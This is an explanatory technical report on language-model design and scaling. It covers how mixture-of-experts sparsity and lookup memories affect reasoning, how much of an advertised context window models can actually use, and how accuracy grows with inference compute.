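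Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of storage and arithmetic in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained a large family of 16-layer models, each on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which came from mathematical texts. The models came in three widths and had 8 to 256 experts in each layer, of which 2 to 16 were active for each token. Adding experts while keeping the width and the number of active experts fixed increases storage but leaves the arithmetic almost unchanged.

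As the researchers added experts, pre-training loss fell steadily and scores rose on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the sensible ending to a short passage. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, performance improved at first and then got worse, even as pre-training loss kept falling. The same happened on GSM-Plus, a harder variant. Loss on the correct answers also got worse, so the decline wasn't just a result of how the researchers scored the answers. Models with more active parameters reached a better result before declining.

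The peak came at about 20 training tokens per stored parameter. With 125 billion training tokens, that means a model of roughly 6 billion parameters, or about 64 experts per layer at width 1,024. Models with 256 experts had only about 5 tokens per parameter. If two experts are active for each token and the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert trains on about 31 billion tokens when there are 8 per layer, but on less than 1 billion when there are 256. Nakamura and colleagues argue that this little training may be enough to store facts but not to learn to reason.

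The researchers tested whether two common methods could repair the damage. They trained the finished models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K's practice problems. Separately, they had each model answer every test problem 128 times and took the most frequent answer. Both methods raised scores, but the models with too many parameters for their data still did worse than smaller ones. Current reasoning models are trained with far more reinforcement learning than the researchers used, and that much might close the gap.

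At the same number of tokens per parameter, models that used more computation per token, by activating more experts, did better on the mathematics problems. With few active parameters, models did best on mathematics when they had many experts to choose from, but with more active parameters, denser models, which activate a larger share of their experts, did better. Models trained mostly on Python code showed the same shift on two programming tests.

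A large sparse model could still reason well despite these results. Every model trained on the same amount of text, and Nakamura and colleagues expect that more text would move the best design towards more experts, even for reasoning. A developer who doubles both the number of experts and the training text may see no decline in reasoning. Changing the learning rate or the initial parameters produced a similar gap between pre-training loss and mathematics scores, which suggests that the problem is in how models generalise and isn't specific to experts.

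The experiments show how loss can fall while reasoning gets worse. A model can predict its training text better, and so reduce its loss, by learning general methods or by memorising more of the text, but only the methods help it solve unfamiliar problems. Jelassi and colleagues found a sign of memorisation in models trained on mathematics. All of them did better on problems from their training data than on new ones of the same type, and the gap was wider for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, except among the smallest models.

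The two studies disagree on whether models with the same loss reason equally well. In the earlier study, dense and mixture-of-experts models did about equally well, while in the later one, models with more active parameters did better. The studies used different training texts and sizes, and neither tested what caused the difference in results.

### Looking up phrases instead of computing them

Experts store knowledge in the same matrices that they use to process it. A lookup memory keeps some of that knowledge in a separate table. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) present Engram, a lookup memory developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. They argue that ordinary models waste layers on recognising familiar phrases. In an example they reproduce from earlier work, a model processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its vector for "Wales" first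 represents the country, then the title, and only at the sixth layer Diana herself.

Engram replaces part of this work with a lookup. It first merges variants of the same token, such as those with and without a capital letter. At the word "Wales", it then takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales". Each phrase goes through eight hash functions, which are fixed recipes for turning text into a number, to get eight row numbers. Engram reads the vectors stored in those rows and joins them into one long vector e. Two phrases may share a row under one hash function, but they are very unlikely to do so under all eight.

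The table returns the same vectors for "Princess of Wales" whether the text is about Diana or a ship of that name. The model therefore needs a way to ignore them, and Engram provides one by computing a key and a value from e, much as attention does:

k = W₁e,  v = W₂e

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

Here h is the model's current vector for the token, d is the number of entries in h, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ in training. Engram multiplies v by α, blends in the results for a few earlier tokens, and adds the outcome to h. If the stored phrase doesn't fit the context, α is close to 0 and the lookup has little effect. Engram reads the same number of rows per token however long the table is. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, a provider can fetch the rows early from cheaper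 memory.

Cheng and colleagues first tested how much of a model's storage should go into such a table. In models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, they replaced varying numbers of experts with table rows while keeping total and active parameters fixed. Loss was lowest when the table took 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters. At about 60%, loss was no better than with experts alone, and above that it was worse. Storage in a table evidently can't replace much of the processing that experts do.

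They then trained two models of 26.7 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens, each with 3.8 billion parameters active. One had 72 experts to choose from in each layer. The other had 55 and put the 5.7 billion parameters this saved into a table. The model with the table did better on every benchmark reported. Its score rose by 5.0 points on BBH, a mixed set of difficult tasks, and by 3.0 on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. (The paper's abstract gives 3.4 for MMLU, but its results table lists that figure for MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the exam.) Scores rose less on the tests closest to pure recall, by 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

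The two models stored the same number of parameters, so the experiment compares ways of organising storage and does not show that more storage helps reasoning more than knowledge. With no added storage, a small gain in recall is to be expected. When the researchers switched off the table in the finished model, its TriviaQA score fell to 29% of its original value, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93% of theirs. Many facts had apparently moved from the experts to the table. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that removing a component the model had trained with is a crude test, so they draw no conclusions from it about reasoning.

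### Does the table free up layers?

The researchers attribute the gain in reasoning to depth. If a lookup recognises "Princess of Wales" at layer 2, the next few layers are free for more useful computation. To test this, they applied the model's output stage to the vectors at intermediate layers and found that the model with the table came close to its final prediction at an earlier layer than the model without it. When they compared the two models layer by layer, the vectors at layer 5 with the table were most similar to those at about layer 12 without it.

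The comparison of layers used the last tokens of named entities, which are the cases Engram should make easier. It shows that the model recognises names earlier, but not that it uses the layers it saves to reason about a mathematics problem. A test with 32,000-token inputs gives better evidence. At equal pre-training loss, the model with the table scored 87.2 and the other scored 77.0 at following chains of variable assignments, which takes some reasoning as well as retrieval.

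Alibaba's Qwen team later tried similar tables in its own models, and one experiment is hard to reconcile with this explanation. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports the results of placing a table of the same size at various layers. A table at layer 25 should come too late to save most layers any work, yet it lowered loss as much as one at layer 2. It also raised the average over nine benchmarks from 45.4 to 47.4, compared with 47.9 for layer 2. On GSM8K the scores were 63.3 and 64.0, against 59.2 with no table. In DeepSeek's own trial, which used a 12-layer model, tables had been less useful the deeper they were placed. Freeing early layers may be part of why tables help, but it probably isn't the whole reason.

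The Qwen team also repeated DeepSeek's exchange of experts for table rows with total parameters held fixed. Both teams found that loss was lowest with about a quarter of the parameters in the table, but only DeepSeek saw benchmark scores rise with it:

| Change after moving about a quarter of the parameters into a table | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | +3.0 | −0.5 |
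| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | +4.7 | −0.1 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | +4.0 | +0.3 |
| BBH (mixed difficult tasks) | +5.0 | −0.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +2.2 | −1.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +2.4 | +0.5 |

The results conflict directly, since both teams made nearly the same change and used the same benchmarks. Training length is one possible reason. Qwen trained its models on 300 tokens per active parameter and DeepSeek on about 69, so Qwen's experts may have learned common phrases well enough without a table. DeepSeek also found that merging variants of a token made a large difference, while Qwen saw no consistent benefit. Until someone varies training length with everything else fixed, the five-point gain on BBH is best treated as a result for one design and training recipe.

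### Larger tables

A provider can also add a table without removing any experts, which increases storage at almost no cost in arithmetic. This is closer to the question of what more storage buys, and the Qwen team tested it with tables of up to 50 million entries:

| Entries in the table | Loss | MMLU | C-Eval | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 62.8 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 59.2 | 32.5 |
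| 5 million | 1.553 | 64.1 | 71.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 37.4 |
| 12.5 million | 1.541 | 64.7 | 72.1 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 37.3 |
| 25 million | 1.534 | 64.7 | 73.8 | 56.0 | 63.1 | 37.0 |
| 50 million | 1.526 | 64.9 | 74.9 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 35.3 |

The first 5 million entries improved every result, and raised the mathematics scores more than the MMLU score. The next 45 million lowered loss by almost as much as the first 5 million had, but did not raise the mathematics scores. Only the scores on the two Chinese exams, C-Eval and CMMLU, rose at every step.

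It is less clear that the larger tables did harm. When the team placed tables of equal size at different layers, GSM8K scores ranged from 61.3 to 65.7 even though loss hardly changed. The two-point drop from the smallest table to the largest is well below that spread. We can safely conclude only that, by 5 million entries, enlarging the table had stopped improving mathematics scores while it was still improving loss.

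DeepSeek's results for a larger table are similar. Cheng and colleagues enlarged the table from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters and kept the same experts. Loss fell again, and scores rose on most tests, including factual recall, BBH and GSM8K. Scores didn't improve on MATH and fell by 2.0 and 2.4 points on two programming tests. They think the larger table needed more training, because its lead in loss was still growing when training ended. This is plausible, since the model was trained on fewer than 7 tokens per stored parameter.

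The Qwen team kept using tables despite their diminishing returns for reasoning. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion parameters in tables and another 125 billion elsewhere. A table that adds little computation can be worth including for its knowledge alone, but it makes the total parameter count an even poorer measure of how well a model reasons.

### A second model as memory

In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that enlarging a separate memory improves a model more per parameter than enlarging the model itself. Their memory is a second transformer rather than a table. To train it, they first recorded the next token at 207 billion positions in a collection of public text. For each position, they searched for others with a similar context and counted which tokens followed them. They then trained the memory to predict both these counts and the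 actual next token. In use, the original model and the memory process the same text in parallel, and the software takes a weighted average of the probabilities they assign to each possible next token.

Adding a memory of 6.9 billion parameters to Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9 to 37.3. The combined model scored slightly higher than Pythia-12B with 39% fewer parameters.

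The comparison is weak evidence about storage, though. The memory started as a trained Pythia model and then went through as much training again, so it is itself a complete language model. Pythia-6.9B alone scores 36.3, only one point below the combination. All of the memory's parameters are also active, so unlike a lookup table, it adds as much computation as any dense model of its size.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the training method improves recall. Wei and colleagues trained a memory and an ordinary model on the same specialised texts with the same amount of computation, then attached each to Qwen3-1.7B. On a biology test, the ordinary model raised the score from 5.4 to 13.0, and the memory raised it to 23.2. The difference was much smaller on a test of Chinese law, where the score was 29.1 with the ordinary model and 30.8 with the memory. The memory was also better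 at continuing passages from its training data word for word, with 49.7% correct against 42.4% for the ordinary model.

It is still unclear whether such a memory helps with reasoning. The 17 benchmarks include no mathematics or programming. One of them, LogiQA, consists of logic puzzles with four possible answers. Every model scored between 21 and 24% on it, with or without a memory. Random guessing would score 25%, so the puzzles were too hard for these models to show whether a memory helps.

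### Benchmarks that mix knowledge with reasoning

Researchers disagree partly because they define reasoning differently. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as a reasoning test, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as a memorisation test. In Nakamura's experiments, HellaSwag scores, like TriviaQA scores, improved whenever loss fell. Picking the likely end of a story may depend mostly on having read many similar stories, so Nakamura's label seems better, at least for models of the size used in those experiments.

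Other tests mix questions of knowledge and reasoning. MMLU includes mathematics problems as well as questions about points of law, which a student either knows or doesn't. ARC-Challenge, which DeepSeek's paper lists among its gains in reasoning, consists of school science questions that are hard to answer without the relevant facts. Some BBH tasks require a model to keep track of objects as people swap them, much like the ball puzzle, while others draw on knowledge of sport or films. A gain of 5.0 points in the average score could come from either kind of task. Questions that combine two facts, such as those in HotpotQA, have a similar problem, because a model that recalls both facts more often will score higher even if it is no better at combining them.

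GSM8K depends much less on facts, so gains there deserve more weight. DeepSeek's table raised the score by 2.2 points with total storage fixed, and Qwen's smallest table raised it by 5.9 points when added to the existing experts. Better recall of facts alone does not easily explain either gain. A lookup memory may help a model understand a problem's wording, or leave the experts more room to learn methods.

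Most of the results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Adding experts improves recall, but it helps reasoning less and can hurt it if the training text doesn't grow as well. Moving some of the existing stored parameters into a table may help with both, though DeepSeek and Qwen disagree. Repeating layers can improve reasoning without adding stored parameters, but it requires more arithmetic. If a developer announces a model with twice the stored parameters and the same number of active ones, it should know more, but any improvement in reasoning is likely to depend more on its training and on how much computation it does for each answer.

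## Does a longer context window let a model reason over more material?

A model has to read the files of a new lawsuit or a company's private source code in its context window. Developers have enlarged context windows from a few thousand tokens in 2023 to a million or more. But a model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well, and how well it does depends heavily on the task.

### Advertised and usable context

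A model's *usable context* for a task is the input length up to which it performs that task about as well as on short input. Usable context therefore varies by task, even though the model has a single advertised window.

Epoch AI estimated the growth of both context windows and usable context from data that end in June 2025. Among models whose windows were in the ten longest at release, window length had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50. Epoch measured usable context with two tests: Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well a model follows a story, and MRCR, which tests whether it can find one passage in a long conversation that also contains a similar one. For each model, Epoch fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and calculated the length at which accuracy would be 80%.

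| Model | Release | Advertised window (tokens) | Input length at 80% accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130,000 | 4,900 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

Llama 4 Scout's context window was about 20,000 times as long as the longest input on which it could reach 80%. OpenAI's o3 had a window one-fiftieth as long and could use more than half of it.

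These lengths are rough estimates. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, so the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is partly an extrapolation. Two earlier releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same version date, but the estimate for one was 123,000 tokens and for the other 14,000. Epoch AI concluded that usable context was probably growing faster than advertised windows, but its interval for the growth rate ran from a factor of 200 to a factor of 20,000 per year, which is too wide to base a forecast on.

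Since then, advertised windows have stopped growing at the largest developers. *The million token models*, a newsletter article, lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus among the models that offered one million tokens in early 2026. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* have the same limit. In December 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents* (Dotson, 2026) still gave one million as the maximum at OpenAI and Anthropic. If windows had grown 30 times a year from a million tokens in June 2025, they would have reached about 160 million by then, or 32 million at 10 times a year.

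The pause doesn't necessarily mean that developers have reached a technical limit. Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 with a 200,000-token window, although it said at the time that the models could accept more than a million tokens, as Simon Willison recalls on his blog. Long inputs are expensive to process, and a larger window is worth selling only if models can use the extra tokens.

### Finding one passage and combining many

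In the best-known early test of long context, the model has to repeat one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long text. Most work requires more than finding one sentence. Suppose an answer depends on ten passages, and a model has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. It will find all ten only about 60% of the time, and it then has to work out what follows from them. Checking a 100-clause contract for contradictions means considering 4,950 pairs of clauses.

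RULER, a benchmark from Nvidia, tests more than finding a single fact in a long text. Its 13 artificial tasks include following chains of variable assignments and collecting information from across the whole text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has an advertised window of 128,000 tokens. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) lists the model's average RULER score as 95.7 at 4,000 tokens, 85.6 at 32,000 and 42.2 at 128,000. By this measure, its usable context is perhaps an eighth of its advertised window, and less for a user who can't accept a drop of a few points.

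Early explanations of such declines focused on retrieval. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models used a passage less reliably when it was near the middle of the input than at the beginning or end. *NoLiMa* (2025), by Modarressi and colleagues, showed that retrieval also gets worse when the question and the relevant passage share few words. For example, a model asked who is a vegetarian might easily find the sentence "Anna is a vegetarian" but miss one in which Anna sends back her soup because it contains bacon.

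### The same problem in a longer text

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer input makes a model perform worse even when it can find everything it needs. They split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and varied only the amount of text between them, which came from essays by the investor Paul Graham. Three of the four tasks came from standard benchmarks: GSM8K (math problems), MMLU (exam questions) and HumanEval (programming exercises). In the fourth, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three of them.

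The researchers made retrieval as easy as they could by keeping the evidence in one block at the beginning. To check that the models could retrieve it, they ran a separate test in which the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any deviation counted as a failure. They used the same small Llama model and Mistral-7B, another open model, which has a window of 32,000 tokens.

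| Score in %, original problem → 30,000 tokens | Llama, solving | Llama, reciting | Mistral, solving | Mistral, reciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 96 → 11 | 100 → 83 | 68 → 2 | 100 → 99 |
| GSM8K | 88 → 76 | 99 → 89 | 71 → 36 | 95 → 85 |
| MMLU | 63 → 39 | 97 → 97 | 54 → 34 | 97 → 69 |
| HumanEval | 57 → 10 | 100 → 89 | 35 → 0 | 82 → 91 |

Much of the loss came early. At 7,500 tokens, Llama's accuracy on the sums had already dropped by 59 points, from 96% to 37%, while its recitation score had dropped by only 8. Mistral's results on the same task are even harder to blame on retrieval, because at 30,000 tokens it could recite 99% of the problems and solve 2% of them. (That length is close to Mistral's limit, but it is less than a quarter of Llama's.)

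The test has a gap because the models recited and solved the problems in separate runs. A model that could find the evidence when told to recite it may not have looked for it when told only to solve the problem. In one example from the paper, however, the model found the evidence and still failed. The problem stated that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1, and then, after 25,000 blank spaces, asked for x2 + 46. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

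Larger models of the period were much more robust. With 30,000 spaces as filler, GPT-4o still added up the variables perfectly and lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU, but guessing would score 25%, so it had probably stopped answering in the required form. Spaces are less disruptive than essays, but the small Llama model still lost 48 points on the sums when they were used. A forecaster shouldn't assume that the steep falls in small models carry over to large ones.

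Du and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, and then a fresh prompt presents only that copy and the question. On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The procedure added 5.6 points even without filler, so the shorter input probably accounts for most of the gain. GPT-4o, which had less lost accuracy to recover, gained at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER. On the harder task, it still scored 8 points lower at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000.

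The remedy fails if the model copies the wrong passages. On RULER, the smaller models did worse with it because they made too many retrieval mistakes. The model must also be able to tell what is relevant before it starts to reason.

### Retrieval after reasoning

A model often has to do part of a calculation to determine which figure to look up. Whitecross and Rahimi tested this on five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a long dictionary of keys and values. The prompt either named the key or gave a math problem whose answer was the key. At every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the models retrieved the value much less reliably when they had to solve a problem first, although they still solved the problems correctly. The researchers call this effect *lost in thought*.

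In the middle of a response, they then inserted the correct key and the exact text that precedes the value in the dictionary, so that the model only had to copy what came next. The models still frequently invented a value. The errors therefore seem to come mostly from copying from the input after a stretch of reasoning, and less from deciding what to copy.

The paper's remedy, RecaLLM, lets a model quote from its input while it reasons. The model writes a special marker to open a quotation. Until it writes the closing marker, the software allows only tokens that continue some passage in the input or in the model's own earlier text. This makes every quotation exact, though it may be irrelevant. To teach the models to choose relevant quotations, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples and rewarded both a correct answer and a quotation of the right evidence.

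When a lookup followed a math problem, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23.0% to 97.6% on short inputs and from 7.5% to 86.3% on long ones. Its training included that kind of task, so a large gain was expected. On RULER, which only resembles some of the training tasks, it gained 6.8 points at 4,000 tokens and 16.1 at 128,000.

If a chain of thought makes the source material harder to copy, thinking at length can cancel some of the benefit of a long window. But Whitecross and Rahimi's five models are small, and larger models may be less affected, as they were by blank spaces.

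### Whole books

*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is designed to test whether a model can combine evidence from different parts of a novel. The model reads a short invented account of a character's life before the novel begins and judges whether it fits the novel. In one account, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, goes to Goa and studies an Indian medical text. Human annotators rejected it because Faria never shows any knowledge of medicine and doesn't speak Hindi. The set contains 795 such accounts for characters from 13 books. By the researchers' count, 88% of the accounts require evidence from more than one part of the book.

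The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 on a measure that penalises both missed contradictions and false alarms. People who knew the books scored 81.7 on a sample of 100 accounts. The difference was larger when the researchers also checked the reasons. Human readers gave a correct answer for a valid reason in 79% of cases, compared with 43 to 51% for the models checked this way.

These scores are weak evidence about long windows, though, because the models weren't given the full novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.1 without any of the text, relying on what it had learned in training. In the other main setup, a search supplied 40 passages, about 20,000 tokens in all, and Gemini's score fell to 60.7. Like several other models, it began to reject too many accounts, often over minor or debatable inconsistencies. Training a smaller model on about 700 of the accounts didn't help either.

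PRELUDE therefore shows that the models of 2025 were poor at this kind of judgement when they worked from memory or from excerpts, but it leaves open how well they would have done with the whole book in the context window. It also found that GPT-4o did best with about 20,000 tokens of retrieved passages and got worse with more.

### Why performance falls with length

Du and colleagues varied the filler, which helps separate the possible causes. The table gives the change in Llama's accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each filler. In the masked version, the model could not attend to the filler.

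| Filler | Sum of three variables | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | −85 | −12 | −24 | −48 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | −48 | −7 | −20 | −32 |
| Spaces before both, evidence next to question | −20 | −7 | −19 | −18 |
| Masked tokens between evidence and question | −50 | −20 | −21 | −50 |

One possible cause is that attention has to spread over more tokens. An attention head turns each similarity score s into a weight proportional to eˢ, and the weights add up to 1. If the relevant token scores 10 higher than each of n other tokens, its weight is

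e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n)

If the difference in scores stays the same, the attention weight on the relevant token falls from 96% with 1,000 other tokens to 42% with 30,000 and 2% with a million. To keep the weight constant, the difference has to grow with the logarithm of the number of other tokens. Adding spaces before the evidence, which doesn't move it away from the question, still lowered Llama's score by 7 to 20 points, as expected if extra tokens draw attention away. The formula doesn't set a fixed limit, because training can produce larger differences in scores.

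The spread of attention over filler can't explain the drop in accuracy in the masked version, where the filler received no attention. The model could attend only to the text of the short problem, but the question was further from the evidence, and accuracy fell at least as much as with visible spaces. Distance alone must have caused some of the drop.

A likely reason is that training data contains relatively few pairs of tokens that are far apart. Most texts are short, and even a text of 100,000 tokens contains 99,000 pairs of tokens that are 1,000 apart but only 1,000 pairs that are 99,000 apart. Du and colleagues connect their result to an explanation in earlier work based on such an imbalance. But a long block of masked tokens is an unusual input, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect of distance.

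The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of long training examples fully explains why models do worse on long inputs. ProLong, an open model trained on sequences of up to 512,000 tokens, scored 92.3 on the RULER benchmark at 4,000 tokens but only 46.8 at 128,000 in a comparison by Whitecross and Rahimi. Their own models improved at 128,000 tokens after extra training on examples of at most 10,000 tokens. But the models they started from already accepted long inputs, so the short examples may have taught them to use an ability they already had.

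Essays hurt Llama's performance more than spaces did on all four tasks, and passages that closely resemble the target seem to be especially harmful. The number of these similar passages can evidently matter more than the length of the text. The estimate of 877,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro rests partly on a version of MRCR with one similar passage in the conversation. Epoch AI notes that with seven, the same model scored above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens.

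A model's own writing may also interfere with its use of the context. Whitecross and Rahimi hypothesize that the words a model produces while reasoning compete with the passage it has to copy. Greater distance from the passage explains their result less well, because even a short stretch of reasoning had a large effect. Epoch AI describes a similar problem in long conversations, where a model can give so much weight to earlier mistakes that users prefer to start again. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, some models go off course and lose large sums well before their context windows are full.

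These causes need different remedies. Attending to fewer tokens should help with spreading, and training on longer texts should help with distance. Neither would stop a model from confusing two nearly identical passages, such as emails in a long thread that give earlier and final versions of the same figure.

### How much of the decline remains

One developer's results suggest that a longer context now reduces retrieval accuracy only slightly when nothing else in the text closely resembles the target fact. *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), from Subquadratic, a start-up that specialises in long context, reports near-perfect retrieval of a single planted fact (a "needle") at up to 12 million tokens.

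Scores are much lower and less consistent on MRCR v2, a newer version of the test with similar passages. *The million token models* gives 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens and 26.3% for Google's Gemini. A May 2026 article in The New Stack, quoted by SoylentNews, put GPT-5.5 first with 74.0% and gave Claude Opus 4.7 32.2%. Surprisingly, Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6. The two figures may come from different lengths or settings. If they don't, the update made the model much worse at this test. Either way, a recent release date and a million-token window don't guarantee that a model can tell similar passages apart.

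Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (December 2026) has the newest scores for combining several documents. On the AA-LCR test, the company lists 84.5% for its own Savant, 84.2% for GPT-6 Luna, 82.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 81.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 72.3% for Gemini Hydrogen. If the figures are right, several current models can combine documents fairly well. Measuring how much of the remaining error is due to length would take a second score on the same questions with the irrelevant text removed, as in the experiments of Du and colleagues.

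Savant has a window of four million tokens, and Subquadratic claims a RULER score of 92.6% at that length. The model attends to only some earlier tokens, which it selects by their content. The company's previous model selected 0.13% of all pairs of tokens. This approach suits searching for a few facts in a large archive. Judging whether an invented past fits an entire novel would be a harder test, because the relevant evidence may be something missing, such as a skill that a character never shows. The company published the scores itself and lists no other model for RULER at four million tokens, so they remain claims until outsiders repeat the tests.

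Customers seem to be cautious about long inputs. Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson that the businesses his company works with usually keep to 100,000 or 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. Whedon has an interest in saying so because he sells an alternative, and price may explain part of the restraint. But given the MRCR scores, keeping inputs short would also be sensible for anyone whose documents contain many similar passages, as contracts, financial filings and source code usually do.

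## What does thinking for longer buy?

Once a model has the material it needs in its context window, it can use a little compute or a lot before it answers, and many current models have a setting for this. Extra inference compute can go into one longer chain of thought or many separate attempts at the same problem.

A model could use 100,000 tokens to write one chain of that length or ten chains of 10,000. The ten chains can run in parallel and finish in about a tenth of the time. They also take less arithmetic, because each token attends to fewer earlier ones. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the single chain needs about 1.8 times as many operations as the ten short ones. But the long chain has ten times as many serial steps, which lets the model build on a result it reached 50,000 tokens earlier. With separate chains, the user also has to choose among ten answers.

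### Why each extra point costs more

Accuracy often rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's rule of thumb in *How well does RL scale?* (2025) is that 100 times as much inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80% on many reasoning benchmarks, such as the American school mathematics competition AIME.

Suppose a model follows that line exactly, scoring 20% at 1,000 tokens per question, 50% at 10,000 and 80% at 100,000. Each doubling of tokens adds about 9 points. Going from 20% to 23% takes about 260 more tokens per question, while going from 77% to 80% takes about 21,000 more. At $10 per million tokens, running 1,000 questions costs $10 for a score of 20% and $1,000 for a score of 80%. The line has to flatten before it reaches 100%, and some models level off well below 80%.

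One likely reason for this shape is that the problems in a benchmark need very different amounts of work. If 9% of them take between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, another 9% take between 2,000 and 4,000, and so on, then each doubling of the budget adds 9 points.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has evidence of such a spread. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person would need for each of 289 software engineering and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any AI agent needed. Longer tasks took more tokens. AISI estimates that tokens rise with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which would mean that they grow no faster than human time. But its round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week imply a much steeper rise.

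Another AISI result also suggests a steeper rise. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, 20 times as many, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours, 7 times as long. By this measure, a tenfold increase in budget multiplies task length by about 4.5, which sounds much better than adding a fixed number of points to a score. A forecaster should therefore check which measure a claim about returns to compute uses.

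### Scores at larger token budgets

Most published scores come from a single, fairly small token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budgets on five benchmarks to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, which is 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and added earlier AISI results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks. These budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. If every call counts the whole context again, an agent with 100,000 tokens of context uses 10 million in 100 calls, so the budgets don't measure the length of a chain of thought.

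Scores kept rising well past the usual token budgets on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). AISI reports a gain of about 25% in software engineering when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. About 8% of its own short cybersecurity tasks went unsolved with budgets below 10 million. One much longer exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On such exercises, the performance of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million.

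Newer models generally gained more from a large token budget than older ones. AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, the length of cybersecurity tasks they can complete is growing about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore hide part of the progress between generations. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

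Ord thinks the curve may become less steep once a chain outgrows the context window and the model has to continue from a summary. He notes that published curves usually stop before that point. McFadyen and colleagues went past it. Their software replaced older text with a summary at 130,000 tokens, and scores on several benchmarks kept improving for millions more tokens. But they had no comparison without summaries, so the slope may still have dropped.

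More compute didn't help everywhere. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast between two security benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of offensive exercises, agents solved more tasks with larger budgets. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate an attack by searching logs, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other models. Extra spending often went on more searches after an agent had already overlooked the important field.

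### Many attempts and one answer

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers call the average of this chance over a set of problems *coverage*, or pass@k. If p is 5% for every problem, coverage is 51% after 14 attempts, 90% after 45 and over 99% after 100. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), an open model solved 15.9% of a set of real programming problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

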